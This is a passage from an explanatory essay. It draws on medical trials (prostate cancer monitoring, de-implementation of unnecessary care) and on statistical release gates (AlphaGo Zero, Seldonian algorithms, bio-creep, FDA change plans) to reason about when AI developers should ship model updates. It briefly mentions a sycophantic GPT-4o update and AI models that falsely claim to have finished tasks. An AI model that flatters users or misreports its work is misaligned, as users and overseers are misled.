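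Men on active monitoring had a blood test every three months in the first year and every six to twelve months after that. The test measured prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level often rises as the cancer grows. If the level rose by at least 50% within 12 months, or if the man or his doctor became concerned for any other reason, the team reviewed the case and could continue monitoring, do more tests or treat the cancer.

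Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) reported the results after a median of 15 years in *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*. Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues reported the side effects, the last three rows below:

| Outcome | Active monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
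| Had surgery or radiotherapy at some point | 61.1% | 90.4% | 92.5% |
| Needed pads for urinary leakage, years 7 to 12 | 9–11% | 18–24% | 3–8% |
| Had erections sufficient for intercourse, year 7 | 30% | 18% | 27% |
| Had faecal leakage by year 12 | 6% | 6% | 12% |

Men whose prostate cancer was monitored were about as likely to be alive as those treated at once, and nearly four in ten of the monitored men avoided both surgery and radiotherapy. But their cancer was twice as likely to spread. Only 45 men in the trial died of prostate cancer, too few to rule out a modest difference in deaths between the groups. Monitoring could be a sensible choice for a man who most wants to avoid incontinence, and surgery for one who most fears the cancer spreading.

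Waiting was also hard on some patients. For *Strategies adopted by men to deal with uncertainty and anxiety* (2020), Wade, Donovan and colleagues interviewed 20 monitored men repeatedly over several years. One had heard that "alarm bells would ring" if his results passed certain limits, but two years after his diagnosis he still didn't know what the limits were. Men coped better when they trusted the team and when staff were clear about what the tests could and couldn't detect. In monitoring programmes generally, about 30% of switches to treatment happen without any sign that the cancer has progressed.

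Doctors have since made the plan stricter. In modern *active surveillance*, they add scans and repeat biopsies to the blood tests (Rodríguez-Parras, Román-Ramos and colleagues, 2026, *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*). Across 349 US practices, the share of low-risk patients under active surveillance rose from 26.5% in 2014 to 59.6% in 2021, although individual practices ranged from 4% to 78%. In a study of 21,282 men in Ontario, cancer survival after ten years was about one percentage point lower among men under surveillance than among men treated at once. Doctors and patients had chosen the treatments, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

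### How far the comparison with AI holds

The CAST drugs and OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update failed in a similar way. Doctors saw the extra heartbeats disappear, and OpenAI saw that users liked the new model, but neither measure showed the harm. OpenAI's A/B test had a control group, which doctors lacked before CAST, but the CAST researchers would also have declared the treatment a success if they had counted only extra heartbeats.

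Developers could also copy the sham procedure, since users may rate a model differently just because they know it is new. A developer could tell volunteers that they might receive a new version, then leave half of them on the current model without saying which half. The difference in ratings between the two halves would measure the effect of the update itself, at least until users recognised the new model's style.

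A reviewer who holds back an update may get the blame if things go badly, as may a doctor who advises waiting. But few users ask for a particular routine update, so in that respect a developer should find it easier to do nothing than a doctor, whose patient has usually come for help. The pressure on a reviewer comes more from colleagues, managers and rival companies.

A patient's illness may also get worse without treatment, as it did for some of the monitored men in ProtecT. The current model doesn't deteriorate while the developer waits, although its knowledge becomes dated and people may find new ways to misuse it. Most users of a working model are therefore more like healthy people offered a screening test than patients with angina, but users do need an update that repairs a serious fault. The ORBITA trials suggest that reviewers could also ask how much the candidate can add to what users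 already have.

Disagreements between doctors limit the damage from a bad idea, because some patients will have a doctor who never adopted it. When a developer replaces an AI model for millions of people at once, those users have no such protection.

Software is easier to reverse than surgery. Removing a prostate is permanent, which is a strong reason to monitor the patient before operating. An update that the developer can roll back is more like a drug that the patient can stop taking, although some patients in the CAST trial died before the drugs were stopped.

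The medical method helps least with slow social harms. A placebo trial works because treating one patient has little effect on the others. Suppose a new chatbot makes students less willing to work through hard problems, and teachers respond by setting easier ones. Students who still have the old version get the easier work too, so comparing the two groups would miss much of the harm. To measure it, researchers would have to keep whole schools or regions on different versions for years, but developers replace their models every few months.

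## Trials of programmes to reduce unnecessary care

Many doctors keep giving a treatment even after a trial shows that it does no good. Health researchers call organised efforts to reduce or stop such care *de-implementation*. They have tested more than 200 of these programmes by randomly choosing which doctors, practices or patients take part. Most seem to reduce unnecessary care somewhat, but much of it usually remains.

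Raudasoja, Parpia and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care*, reviewed 140 randomised trials, 75 of which aimed to reduce antibiotic use. The programme with the best evidence combines education for doctors with *audit and feedback*, in which someone measures how often each doctor gives a treatment and tells the doctor the result. Across 20 trials, this combination had an odds ratio of 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.84) compared with no programme.

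The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40% of patients would normally get an unnecessary treatment, the odds are 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 0.73 gives odds of 0.49, which means that 33% of patients still get the treatment. The programme therefore prevents it for seven out of every 100 patients.

The same calculation for other programmes gives these results:

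| Programme | Trials | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Patients treated, instead of 40% | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education for doctors | 11 | 0.86 (0.72–1.03) | 36% | Low |
| Audit and feedback | 6 | 0.82 (0.67–1.00) | 35% | Low |
| Education for patients | 4 | 0.70 (0.30–1.66) | 32% | Low |
| Education for doctors, with audit and feedback | 20 | 0.73 (0.63–0.84) | 33% | Moderate |
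| Education for doctors and patients | 10 | 0.64 (0.50–0.83) | 30% | Low |
| All three | 5 | 0.57 (0.33–1.00) | 28% | Low |

Programmes that combine several measures appear to work better than those that use only one, but few trials compared programmes directly. The evidence on educating patients alone is especially limited. The four trials that tested it had a median follow-up of 24 days, and their combined result is compatible with anything from a large fall in unnecessary care to a rise.

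A health service that copies the best-supported programme may not get the average result. Raudasoja and colleagues estimated that the programme's odds ratio in a new setting could be from 0.41 to 1.30. In the example above, this would mean that between 21% and 46% of patients get the treatment. More intensive versions did better, with an odds ratio of 0.59, compared with 0.82 for less intensive ones.

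The results also depended on how researchers assigned doctors to the programme or the comparison. The odds ratio was 0.65 when they assigned whole groups, such as practices, and 1.00, meaning no effect, when they assigned individuals. Doctors in the same practice talk to each other, so a programme for some of them may also influence the rest, which would hide its effect. But trials that assign whole practices often include only about two dozen, so the two groups may differ from the start. Raudasoja and colleagues considered the contrast too unreliable to draw conclusions from.

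### Other reviews of the evidence

*What are Effective Strategies to Reduce Low-Value Care?* (Heus, van Dulmen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 121 trials, including some in hospitals and nursing homes. In the 73 trials with suitable data, the programmes reduced low-value care by a median of 17% more than usual practice did, and the middle half of the results ranged from 7% to 42%. Programmes with several measures did little better than those with one (20% against 15%). But in trials that compared two programmes, the one with more measures tended to produce a larger reduction, and this comparison is fairer because the doctors and the treatment were the same.

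The size of the reduction also depends on what researchers count. In the 25 trials that counted only low-value care, the median reduction was 46%. Most trials counted all use of a treatment, including use that patients needed. Suppose doctors write 100 antibiotic prescriptions, 40 of them unnecessary, and a programme eliminates 20 of the unnecessary ones. That halves unnecessary prescribing but reduces total prescribing by only 20%.

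*Effectiveness of de-implementation of low-value healthcare practices* (Kien, Daxenbichler and colleagues, 2024) combined 46 earlier reviews. It excluded another 54 because their methods were too poor to trust. Programmes consistently reduced the use of antibiotics and opioids, but results for laboratory tests and scans were mixed. Changes to doctors' equipment and working routines were among the most promising approaches.

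Many of the underlying trials are weak too. Raudasoja, Falkenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized controlled trials in de-implementation research*, rated 60% of 227 trials at high risk of bias because of missing data. Of these, 33 were missing a lot of data and the other 104 didn't report how much was missing. If the doctors who ignore a programme also stop sending in their figures, the programme will look better than it is. Of the 227 trials, 82% showed at least some of the hoped-for effect, and flaws like these may account for part of that success.

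### Written reasons and comparison with colleagues

These averages don't explain why a programme changes what doctors do. A trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2016 is more informative, because it tested three measures separately and in combination. It covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, and aimed to reduce antibiotics for colds, acute bronchitis and flu, which antibiotics don't cure. All the clinicians first received education on prescribing guidelines. For the next 18 months, each had none, one, two or all three of these measures:

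- **Written justification:** when a clinician prescribed an antibiotic, the record system asked for a reason, which went into the patient's record.
- **Peer comparison:** a monthly email compared the clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with the rates of those who prescribed least.
- **Suggested alternatives:** the record system offered treatments other than antibiotics.

| | Inappropriate prescribing at the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with the control group |
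|---|---|---|---|
| No measure (control group) | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (could be chance) |

Prescribing in the control group fell by 11 points without any of the measures. The education may have helped, or clinicians may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching. Without a control group, a health service would have credited written justification with a fall of 18 points instead of 7. In an earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, clearly inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but the researchers couldn't link the fall to any of the three measures.

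Written justification and peer comparison both leave clinicians free to prescribe antibiotics. Having to write a justification makes it slightly awkward to prescribe them without a good reason, and peer comparison shows clinicians that colleagues with similar patients manage with fewer. Suggesting alternatives may have been less effective because many clinicians already knew about them.

### What happens when the measures stop

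The researchers followed the same practices for another year after ending the measures. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* gives the results, which start from slightly different estimates. Prescribing continued to fall in the control group, from 14.2% to 11.8%. Among clinicians who had been writing justifications, it rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, so the gap between them and the control group narrowed from eight points to less than two. The effect of peer comparison lasted better, with prescribing rising only from 4.8% to 6.3%, and it was the only measure with a statistically significant advantage at the end of the year.

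The researchers suggested that clinicians quickly notice when a prompt disappears from their screen, whereas peer comparison may have made careful prescribing part of their self-image. Debra Goff, an infectious disease pharmacist who was not involved in the trial, told CIDRAP that doctors are competitive and that "public shaming works". In this trial, though, clinicians received the comparison by email, so it was mostly private.

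The effect of feedback doesn't always last so well. In *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*, a study of 29 practices, doctors prescribed antibiotics at 35.2% of visits before a programme of education and peer comparison and 23.0% during it. In the 14 months after the feedback stopped, the rate was 28.9%, so about half of the improvement had gone. Heus and colleagues found that only 12 of their 121 trials measured whether an effect lasted. Nine of those compared a programme with usual care, and four found a lasting benefit.

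### Delayed prescriptions

Doctors sometimes prescribe an antibiotic because they are not quite sure the patient can do without it. They can instead write a *delayed prescription*, advising the patient not to use it unless the illness gets worse or fails to improve within a set time, often three days. Some doctors put a later date on the prescription or ask the patient to come back and collect it. NIHR Evidence's *A strategy of delayed antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections* suggests this could give both doctor and patient a sense of security. The patient waits under a plan that includes treatment if needed, as with active monitoring of prostate cancer.

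*Delayed antibiotic prescribing for respiratory tract infections* (Stuart, Hounkpatin and colleagues, 2021) combined the records of 55,682 patients from 13 studies. Two to four days after seeing the doctor, patients with a delayed prescription had symptoms about as severe as those told to take antibiotics at once. They were ill for slightly longer (11.4 days compared with 10.9). Children under five had slightly worse symptoms with a delayed prescription. Compared with patients who got no prescription, those with a delayed one were a little more satisfied and less likely to return with the same illness or a worse one. More than nine in ten of the patients came from studies in which doctors had chosen the treatment, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

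Delayed prescriptions can also increase antibiotic use if doctors give them to patients who would otherwise have received no prescription. *Delayed antibiotics for respiratory infections*, a review of randomised trials, found that 92% of patients were satisfied with immediate antibiotics, 87% with a delayed prescription and 83% with none. The difference between delayed and no antibiotics could be due to chance. The review concluded that when a doctor feels it is safe not to prescribe, giving no antibiotics and telling the patient to return if necessary probably leads to the least antibiotic use. Delayed prescriptions are therefore most useful for doctors who would otherwise have prescribed immediately.

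### Changing the default

Doctors order many drugs and tests through software, and its design affects what they order. In *The effect of a test ordering software intervention*, researchers removed some laboratory tests from the basic menu that family doctors used and marked tests with coloured dots to show whether official US advice favoured them. Doctors could still order the removed tests, but use of those tests fell from 31.3 to 13.9 per 100 consultations, compared with a fall from 33.8 to 30.8 in the control group. The trial can't separate the effect of the menu from that of the dots.

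A *default* is the option that takes effect unless somebody changes it. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* reviewed nine changes to default settings in hospitals, and all nine changed what doctors ordered. In one hospital, doctors ordered a platelet count after a blood transfusion for 7% of patients. When the test became the default, they ordered it for 59.4%. The figure fell back to 7.5% when the hospital reversed the change, so the doctors had evidently not become convinced that the test was useful. The effect can last if nobody reverses the default, and it continued in the three studies that collected data for a year or more.

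Defaults can increase care as well as reduce it. *Effect of a Default Order vs an Alert* describes a trial in which a hospital system either included a hepatitis C test in the standard orders for new patients or showed doctors a pop-up alert recommending it. More patients were tested when the test was the default. Doctors had to act on the alert or dismiss it, whereas the default test was ordered unless they removed it. Whoever sets a default therefore needs to be right about which option suits most patients.

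### Reminders or reflection

Some researchers think it is better to make doctors reconsider a habit than to steer them past it. *Comparative effectiveness of non-reflective and reflective strategies to favor de-implementation* (Sanchez, Pijoan and colleagues, 2026) reports on the DE-imFAR trial, which tested this idea with 621 family doctors in Spain's Basque Country. The trial aimed to reduce prescriptions of cholesterol-lowering statins to people at low risk of heart disease. All the doctors received on-screen reminders. Those in two of the 13 local health organisations also received a campaign explaining the evidence, and a randomly chosen half of them also received feedback on their own prescribing.

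| | Patients given a potentially inappropriate statin in 2021 | During the year of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders only | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| Reminders and campaign | 7.8% | 3.8% |
| Reminders, campaign and feedback | 7.0% | 4.4% |

After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of an inappropriate statin fell 19% further with the campaign, with or without feedback, than with reminders alone. But the researchers did not assign the campaign at random, and the doctors who received it started with higher rates of inappropriate statins, so they had more room to improve.

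Part of the fall in every group may also be due to how the trial selected doctors. It included only those who had written at least one such prescription in 2021. Suppose two doctors have the same habits, and by chance one prescribes an unnecessary statin that year while the other doesn't. Only the first enters the trial, and that doctor's rate will probably fall the next year even if their habits stay the same. Every group received reminders, so Sanchez and colleagues had no untreated group with which to measure this effect.

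The researchers assigned the feedback at random, and it added no benefit. But only 20 doctors, or 40% by the researchers' count, looked at any of the three reports emailed to them. The trial shows that sending reports is not enough, so it leaves open what happens when doctors read them.

### Publishing lists of unnecessary care

The ABIM Foundation's *Choosing Wisely* campaign relied more on persuasion. It began in the United States in 2012, when nine societies of medical specialists listed 45 tests or treatments that doctors often used without strong evidence. By 2023 more than 80 societies had taken part and the lists contained over 700 recommendations. The campaign also gave patients questions to ask before agreeing to a test or treatment, and inspired more than two dozen similar campaigns abroad.

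The campaign's effect on care was harder to see. *Are Doctors Choosing Wisely Yet?*, in Healthcare Analytics News, drew on surveys from 2014 and 2017 and concluded that the campaign was still far from its goal. In the article, Daniel Wolfson, one of the foundation's leaders, estimated that complete success would save the country close to $200 billion a year.

In *Choosing Wisely*, Wolfson later cited a 2021 review as evidence that health systems were using the recommendations successfully. According to Heus and colleagues, that review found the best results in programmes that combined several measures aimed at clinicians. They also cite research showing that publishing a list is not enough to change practice. The lists are probably most useful for deciding what a hospital should target, but the hospital still has to change its ordering system or give its doctors feedback.

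The US campaign ended in 2023. The foundation stopped maintaining the lists and turned to building trust in health care. That doesn't prove the campaign failed, and the Post-Acute and Long-Term Care Medical Association (2026) still announced five new recommendations under the Choosing Wisely name in May 2026.

### Harm from withholding needed care

A programme can also discourage necessary care. A doctor who has received several warnings about antibiotics might hesitate to give them to a patient with pneumonia. This would look like a success in a count of total prescriptions, because withholding a necessary prescription lowers the total just as much as withholding an unnecessary one.

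Few researchers have looked for this harm. Only 14 of the 140 trials in primary care reported patients' health, and half of those measured repeat consultations or emergency visits. None found that patients did worse. Another 17 measured whether patients still got appropriate care, and one found a possible decrease. Of the 227 trials in the larger, overlapping set, 34 measured appropriate care. It increased in 16, stayed the same in 16 and decreased in two.

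These results are reassuring about common harms, but most trials are too small to rule out rare ones. Even with more than 55,000 patients, Stuart and colleagues couldn't determine whether a delayed prescription was safer than no prescription. Their estimate of the odds of hospital admission or death ranged from 70% lower to 27% higher with a delayed prescription than with none.

Researchers sometimes lack the data they need. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* tested new default quantities for opioid painkillers but had no data on patients' pain or how well they could function, so the trial could easily have missed any patients who were left in pain.

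Focusing on one problem may also draw effort away from another. DE-imFAR was meant to replace unnecessary statins with advice on healthy living, but the share of patients who received advice on diet fell from 36% to 31%. Advice on exercise and smoking also declined slightly more among doctors who received the campaign than among those who had only reminders. The trial can't show whether the programme caused this, but an AI developer could make a similar mistake if it rejected more candidate updates and counted only the regressions it avoided, overlooking the fixes that users had to wait for.

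### What might work for model releases

Nobody has tested these measures on decisions to release AI models, so any lessons for developers are inferences. The trials also leave out some of the pressures that matter most to a developer. Heus and colleagues found almost no trials of financial incentives or regulation, partly because researchers can rarely assign them at random.

Of the measures tested, written justification has the closest counterpart in AI development. A developer could require whoever approves a candidate with a known regression to explain in writing why users should have it anyway. This can influence a single decision, so it could work even though a developer makes few of them. It may be less effective than it was with antibiotics, because a doctor has few good reasons to give an antibiotic for a cold, whereas a team that wants to ship a model can nearly always name a real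 improvement. The *JAMA* trial also suggests that the effect may fade if the developer drops the requirement.

Developers could use a version of the delayed prescription too, but it would differ from an ordinary delayed release. Patients take the antibiotic only if their symptoms get worse, while a delayed model usually ships unless somebody finds a problem. To copy the medical version, the developer would set a deadline and a condition. For example, it might ship the candidate only if a particular test resolved the reviewers' doubt within two weeks, and otherwise treat it as declined. This option would do harm if reviewers used it for candidates they would otherwise have rejected outright.

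Default settings are less likely to work the same way in release decisions. A busy doctor may accept whatever is already on the screen, but a release review involves many people and takes days, so reviewers are unlikely to ship or decline a model because they overlooked the other choice. A default could still affect which side has to justify its position. A published list of unacceptable regressions would probably do little unless the developer also tested for them and gave someone the authority to act on the results.

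Audit and feedback has the best evidence in medicine but is the hardest for AI developers to copy. The clinicians in the *JAMA* trial had an average of 68 relevant visits each over 18 months, and guidelines already classed antibiotics as inappropriate for those illnesses. An AI developer might review 20 candidates a year and would have no comparable guideline for judging which releases were mistakes. If each decision had a 10% chance of being wrong, the developer would have a 12% chance of making no mistakes that year and a 13% chance of making four or more. It could therefore learn little from one year's record about whether its judgement had improved. It would also rarely find out whether a candidate it had declined would have been fine. Developers don't publish how many candidates they decline, so it couldn't easily compare itself with others.

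Feedback could work better on smaller judgements that reviewers make more often. Before each release, they could predict whether each of ten faults, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, would become more or less common. After 20 releases, they would have 200 predictions to check against what happened. Predictions about the same model are not independent, so these would provide less information than 200 separate cases. But reviewers could still learn which faults they tend to underestimate, and whose doubts have usually been justified.

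## Rules that keep the old version unless the new one is shown to be better

A developer can also make release decisions depend less on judgement. It can decide beforehand what evidence it needs to release a new model, and keep the current one unless it gets that evidence. Engineers and regulators have used such rules for years, though mostly for systems whose performance is easier to measure than a chatbot's.

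### The AlphaGo Zero gate

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The program learned from games played by the best version of its neural network so far. After every 1,000 training steps, the newest version played 400 games against the best one and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. DeepMind set the threshold above 50% so that a new version would be unlikely to replace the best one by luck.

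To pass, a candidate had to win at least 221 games. Its chance of doing so depended on how good it really was:

| Candidate's true chance of winning a game | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 48% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 52% | 11% |
| 55% | 48% |
| 60% | 98% |

The gate almost never passed a weaker network, but it rejected nearly nine in ten slightly better ones. These rejections did little harm, because training continued from the newest network whether or not it had passed. If five networks in a row each beat the previous one 52% of the time, the fifth should beat the starting network about 60% of the time and would almost certainly pass. An AI developer that turns down a small improvement can likewise build on it and test the result later.

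DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, had no gate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it kept a single network, updated it continually and always used the latest version to produce games. AlphaZero won 60 games and lost 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The two programs differed in other ways, so the match can't show what effect removing the gate had, but it does show that a program could become very strong without one.

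A bad update did little harm in AlphaZero's training because it only made the practice games slightly worse until the next update, and nobody was relying on the network in the meantime. Requiring evidence that an update is better is more useful when bad updates are common and can hurt people before anyone replaces them. It mostly causes delay when nearly every update is an improvement.

### Testing a candidate on old records

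Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, designed a gate for systems in which a bad update is expensive, such as one that chooses which advertisement to show each visitor to a website. Researchers call the system's way of choosing its *policy*. The algorithm starts with records of what the current policy did and how well each choice turned out, and then takes four steps:

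1. It puts a fifth of the records in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It searches for a policy that does well on the training set and seems likely to pass the coming test. This becomes the candidate.
3. It uses the test set to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's performance. If the user accepts a 5% risk, the true performance should be below this bound at most 5% of the time.
4. If the lower bound reaches the required level, which is usually the current policy's estimated performance, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the current policy can stay in service.

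The algorithm can test a candidate policy before anyone has used it. It does this by giving more weight to past cases where the current policy made choices that the candidate would favour.

The more policies a search tests, the more likely one is to pass by luck. The algorithm therefore chooses one candidate first and tests only that one on fresh records, which keeps the risk at 5%.

This caution requires a lot of data. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, the strictest version of the algorithm never changed the policy when it had 50 recorded attempts, but it found improvements with 900. A version that used a statistical approximation could find improvements with as few as 50. Across all the experiments, the algorithm wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time, although the user had allowed 5%. Because it was stricter than required, it probably rejected some good policies.

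The 5% risk applies to each round of testing, so the total risk grows as a developer keeps using the gate. The original paper gave the limit on the total risk, over any number of rounds, as twice the risk of one round. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to the number of rounds times the risk of each. At 5% per round, the limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

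*Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) proposes limiting the chance of accepting any update that is no better across the whole series of tests, and dividing that limit among them. With a total of 5%, a developer could allow 2.5% for the first test and halve the limit for each later one. But the tenth test would then have a limit of only 0.005%, and would need nearly three times as many test cases as the first to detect the same improvement. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies a similar scheme to AI agents that modify themselves, keeping the existing version when the evidence is unclear.

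### Setting a limit on harm

An update can improve a system's main measure of performance and still do harm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in 2019, therefore let the user define the unwanted behaviour separately. They named their algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Such an algorithm has to satisfy this condition:

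Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the solution it produces. The function g measures the unwanted behaviour, with any value above zero being unacceptable, and δ is the risk of failure that the user will tolerate. If δ is 0.05, the algorithm must have at least a 95% chance of producing a solution for which g is zero or less. A user who wants an update to be no more harmful than the current version can define g as the new version's rate of harm minus the current one's.

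Thomas and colleagues tried this on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, using an algorithm that adjusted insulin doses before meals. A conventional algorithm received a penalty whenever blood sugar fell too low, yet it often proposed doses that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a penalty, just as one reward signal can overwhelm another when a developer trains a chatbot, but no gain can make up for breaking a separate limit.

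The guarantee counts "No Solution Found" as acceptable, so an algorithm that never approved anything would satisfy it. The 95% also applies to all of the algorithm's results, including those where it approves nothing, rather than only to the solutions it approves. If every candidate were harmful, up to 5% could still pass, and every approved solution would be harmful.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic procedure can guarantee, for every possible program, that it will accept every update that is an improvement and reject every update that isn't. The proof uses specially constructed programs, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary test will fail. But a developer still has to decide whether it would rather risk accepting an update that isn't an improvement or rejecting one that is.

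### A gate for language models

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) built a Seldonian algorithm for small language models (1.5 to 3 billion weights). They trained one model to score answers for helpfulness and another to score them for harm. The algorithm trains a candidate to be as helpful as possible within a deliberately strict limit on harm, then tests it on prompts reserved for the test. It returns the candidate only if an upper bound on the average harm score is within the limit.

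They ran 30 trials with an allowed risk of 10%. Every candidate passed, and none turned out to be unsafe. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would happen only 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But because there were no unsafe candidates to reject, the trials are weak evidence of how well the algorithm would detect one.

The same harm model scored the answers throughout, so any harmful answer it scored as harmless would have counted as safe. The limit applies to average harm, so a model could give a few very harmful answers and still pass if the rest were mild enough. The guarantee also holds only if people send the same kinds of prompts after release as were used in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may change how they write, sometimes deliberately to avoid detection.

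### Better, or just not much worse?

A developer also has to choose what standard a candidate must meet. A *superiority test* requires evidence that the candidate is better than the current model. A *non-inferiority test* only requires evidence that it is not worse by more than a set margin. If the margin is 2 points and a test puts the candidate somewhere between 1.5 points worse and 0.5 points better, the candidate passes the non-inferiority test but fails the superiority test.

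Finding no significant difference isn't enough to pass either test. If a small trial puts the candidate between 4 points worse and 2 points better than the current model, the difference isn't significant, but the candidate could be worse by twice the allowed margin. Under a non-inferiority rule, the developer would keep the current model or run a larger trial.

Non-inferiority tests are useful because few updates improve everything. But a developer that uses them repeatedly can let a model get steadily worse. If each update may be one point worse than the last, ten updates can lose ten points without any of them breaking the rule. Drug researchers call this problem *bio-creep*, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the one before.

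In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied bio-creep in software that helps diagnose disease. They measured the software's *sensitivity*, the share of ill patients it identifies, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it was non-inferior on both measures, with a margin of 5 points, and superior on at least one.

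They simulated several policies for approving updates. The table gives the average sensitivity of the software in use over each simulation:

| Policy | Candidates slowly get worse | Candidates improve, then alternate between decline and recovery | Candidates learn from growing data | Each candidate is much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
| Approve every update | Becomes useless | 76.2% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
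| Compare with the latest approved version | 76.1% | 79.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 78.1% | 76.6% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on total errors | 78.4% | 78.7% | 82.5% | 75.3% |

In the first simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse than the approved version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Each update looked like a reasonable trade-off on its own, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures. When each candidate was compared with the latest approved version, sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%. Comparing each candidate with every approved version almost entirely prevented the decline.

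Never updating was the worst policy in the other three simulations. Approving everything was best when candidates reliably improved, which fits AlphaZero's success without a gate. The strictest gate was up to ten points behind approving everything on average, mainly because it took longer to approve good updates. A developer therefore needs some idea of how often its candidates get worse to choose sensibly between these policies.

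The strict policy also depended on patients staying much the same. When Feng and colleagues changed the population so that different versions were better at different times, the policy's average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), is about methods for handling such changes. Chatbot developers have the same problem, because people keep finding new uses for a model.

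### Choosing what to compare with

Bio-creep also affects AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, compare three *anchors*, meaning the level against which the system judges each new version in each category of task. Suppose a model scores 80 on honesty at first, later improves to 95, and may never fall more than 2 points below its anchor:

| Anchor | Lowest score allowed after the model reaches 95 |
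|---|---|
| The version in use | 93 for the next update, then 91, 89 and so on |
| The starting version | 78 |
| The best score so far | 93, however many updates follow |

These figures ignore errors in measuring the scores. Most existing systems compare each update with the version in use, which is also the natural choice for an AI developer deciding whether to replace its current model. Hamm and Zhang show that this lets losses accumulate. Comparing each update with the best score so far prevents that, but the system then accepts fewer updates. An AI developer would also have to keep old scores and run the same tests for years, or run new tests on old models.

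Requiring stronger evidence for updates can greatly reduce the share of accepted updates that make a system worse. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tests a method that limits false improvements in AI agents that keep changing the software around their language model. Under a simple "greedy" gate, 45.59% of the updates the agents accepted made them worse, compared with 2.78% under the new method. The agents also ended with higher scores under the new method than under the best existing statistical gates. They could propose another change almost immediately, so they lost less by rejecting one than an AI developer would.

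### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

Feng and colleagues were responding to a proposal from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Until then, the FDA had approved AI software in a fixed form and reviewed later updates separately. The proposal would let a manufacturer describe in its first application what future updates it planned and how it would check them.

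The FDA now calls such a document a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer can make the changes that the FDA has authorised in the plan without applying again for each one, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024). The FDA first issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is dated August 18, 2025 (Yoo, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025). The guidance explains when a change still needs a new application, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

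A plan makes it easier both to update a device and to reject an update. The manufacturer commits to its checks before it builds the update, when it has no finished product to defend. If the update later fails those checks, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan, and patients keep the version they have. But a plan could still allow bio-creep if it compared each update only with the last one. Feng and colleagues found that the original proposal didn't set specific requirements for these comparisons.

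An AI developer could write a similar plan for routine updates. The plan might let a team change a chatbot's tone or update its knowledge after fixed tests, but require a full review before the model gains a new ability, such as spending a user's money.

### Error budgets

Companies that run large online services stop releasing new versions when the service has failed too often, regardless of how good the next version is. They set a reliability target and treat the failures it permits as an *error budget*. A service that aims to work 99.9% of the time can fail for about 43 of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month. Engineers can keep releasing new versions until failures use up the budget.

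In Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a Google speaker explains that Google's engineers don't aim for 100% reliability because each step closer to it costs far more and benefits users less. A company that tolerated no failures could release almost nothing.

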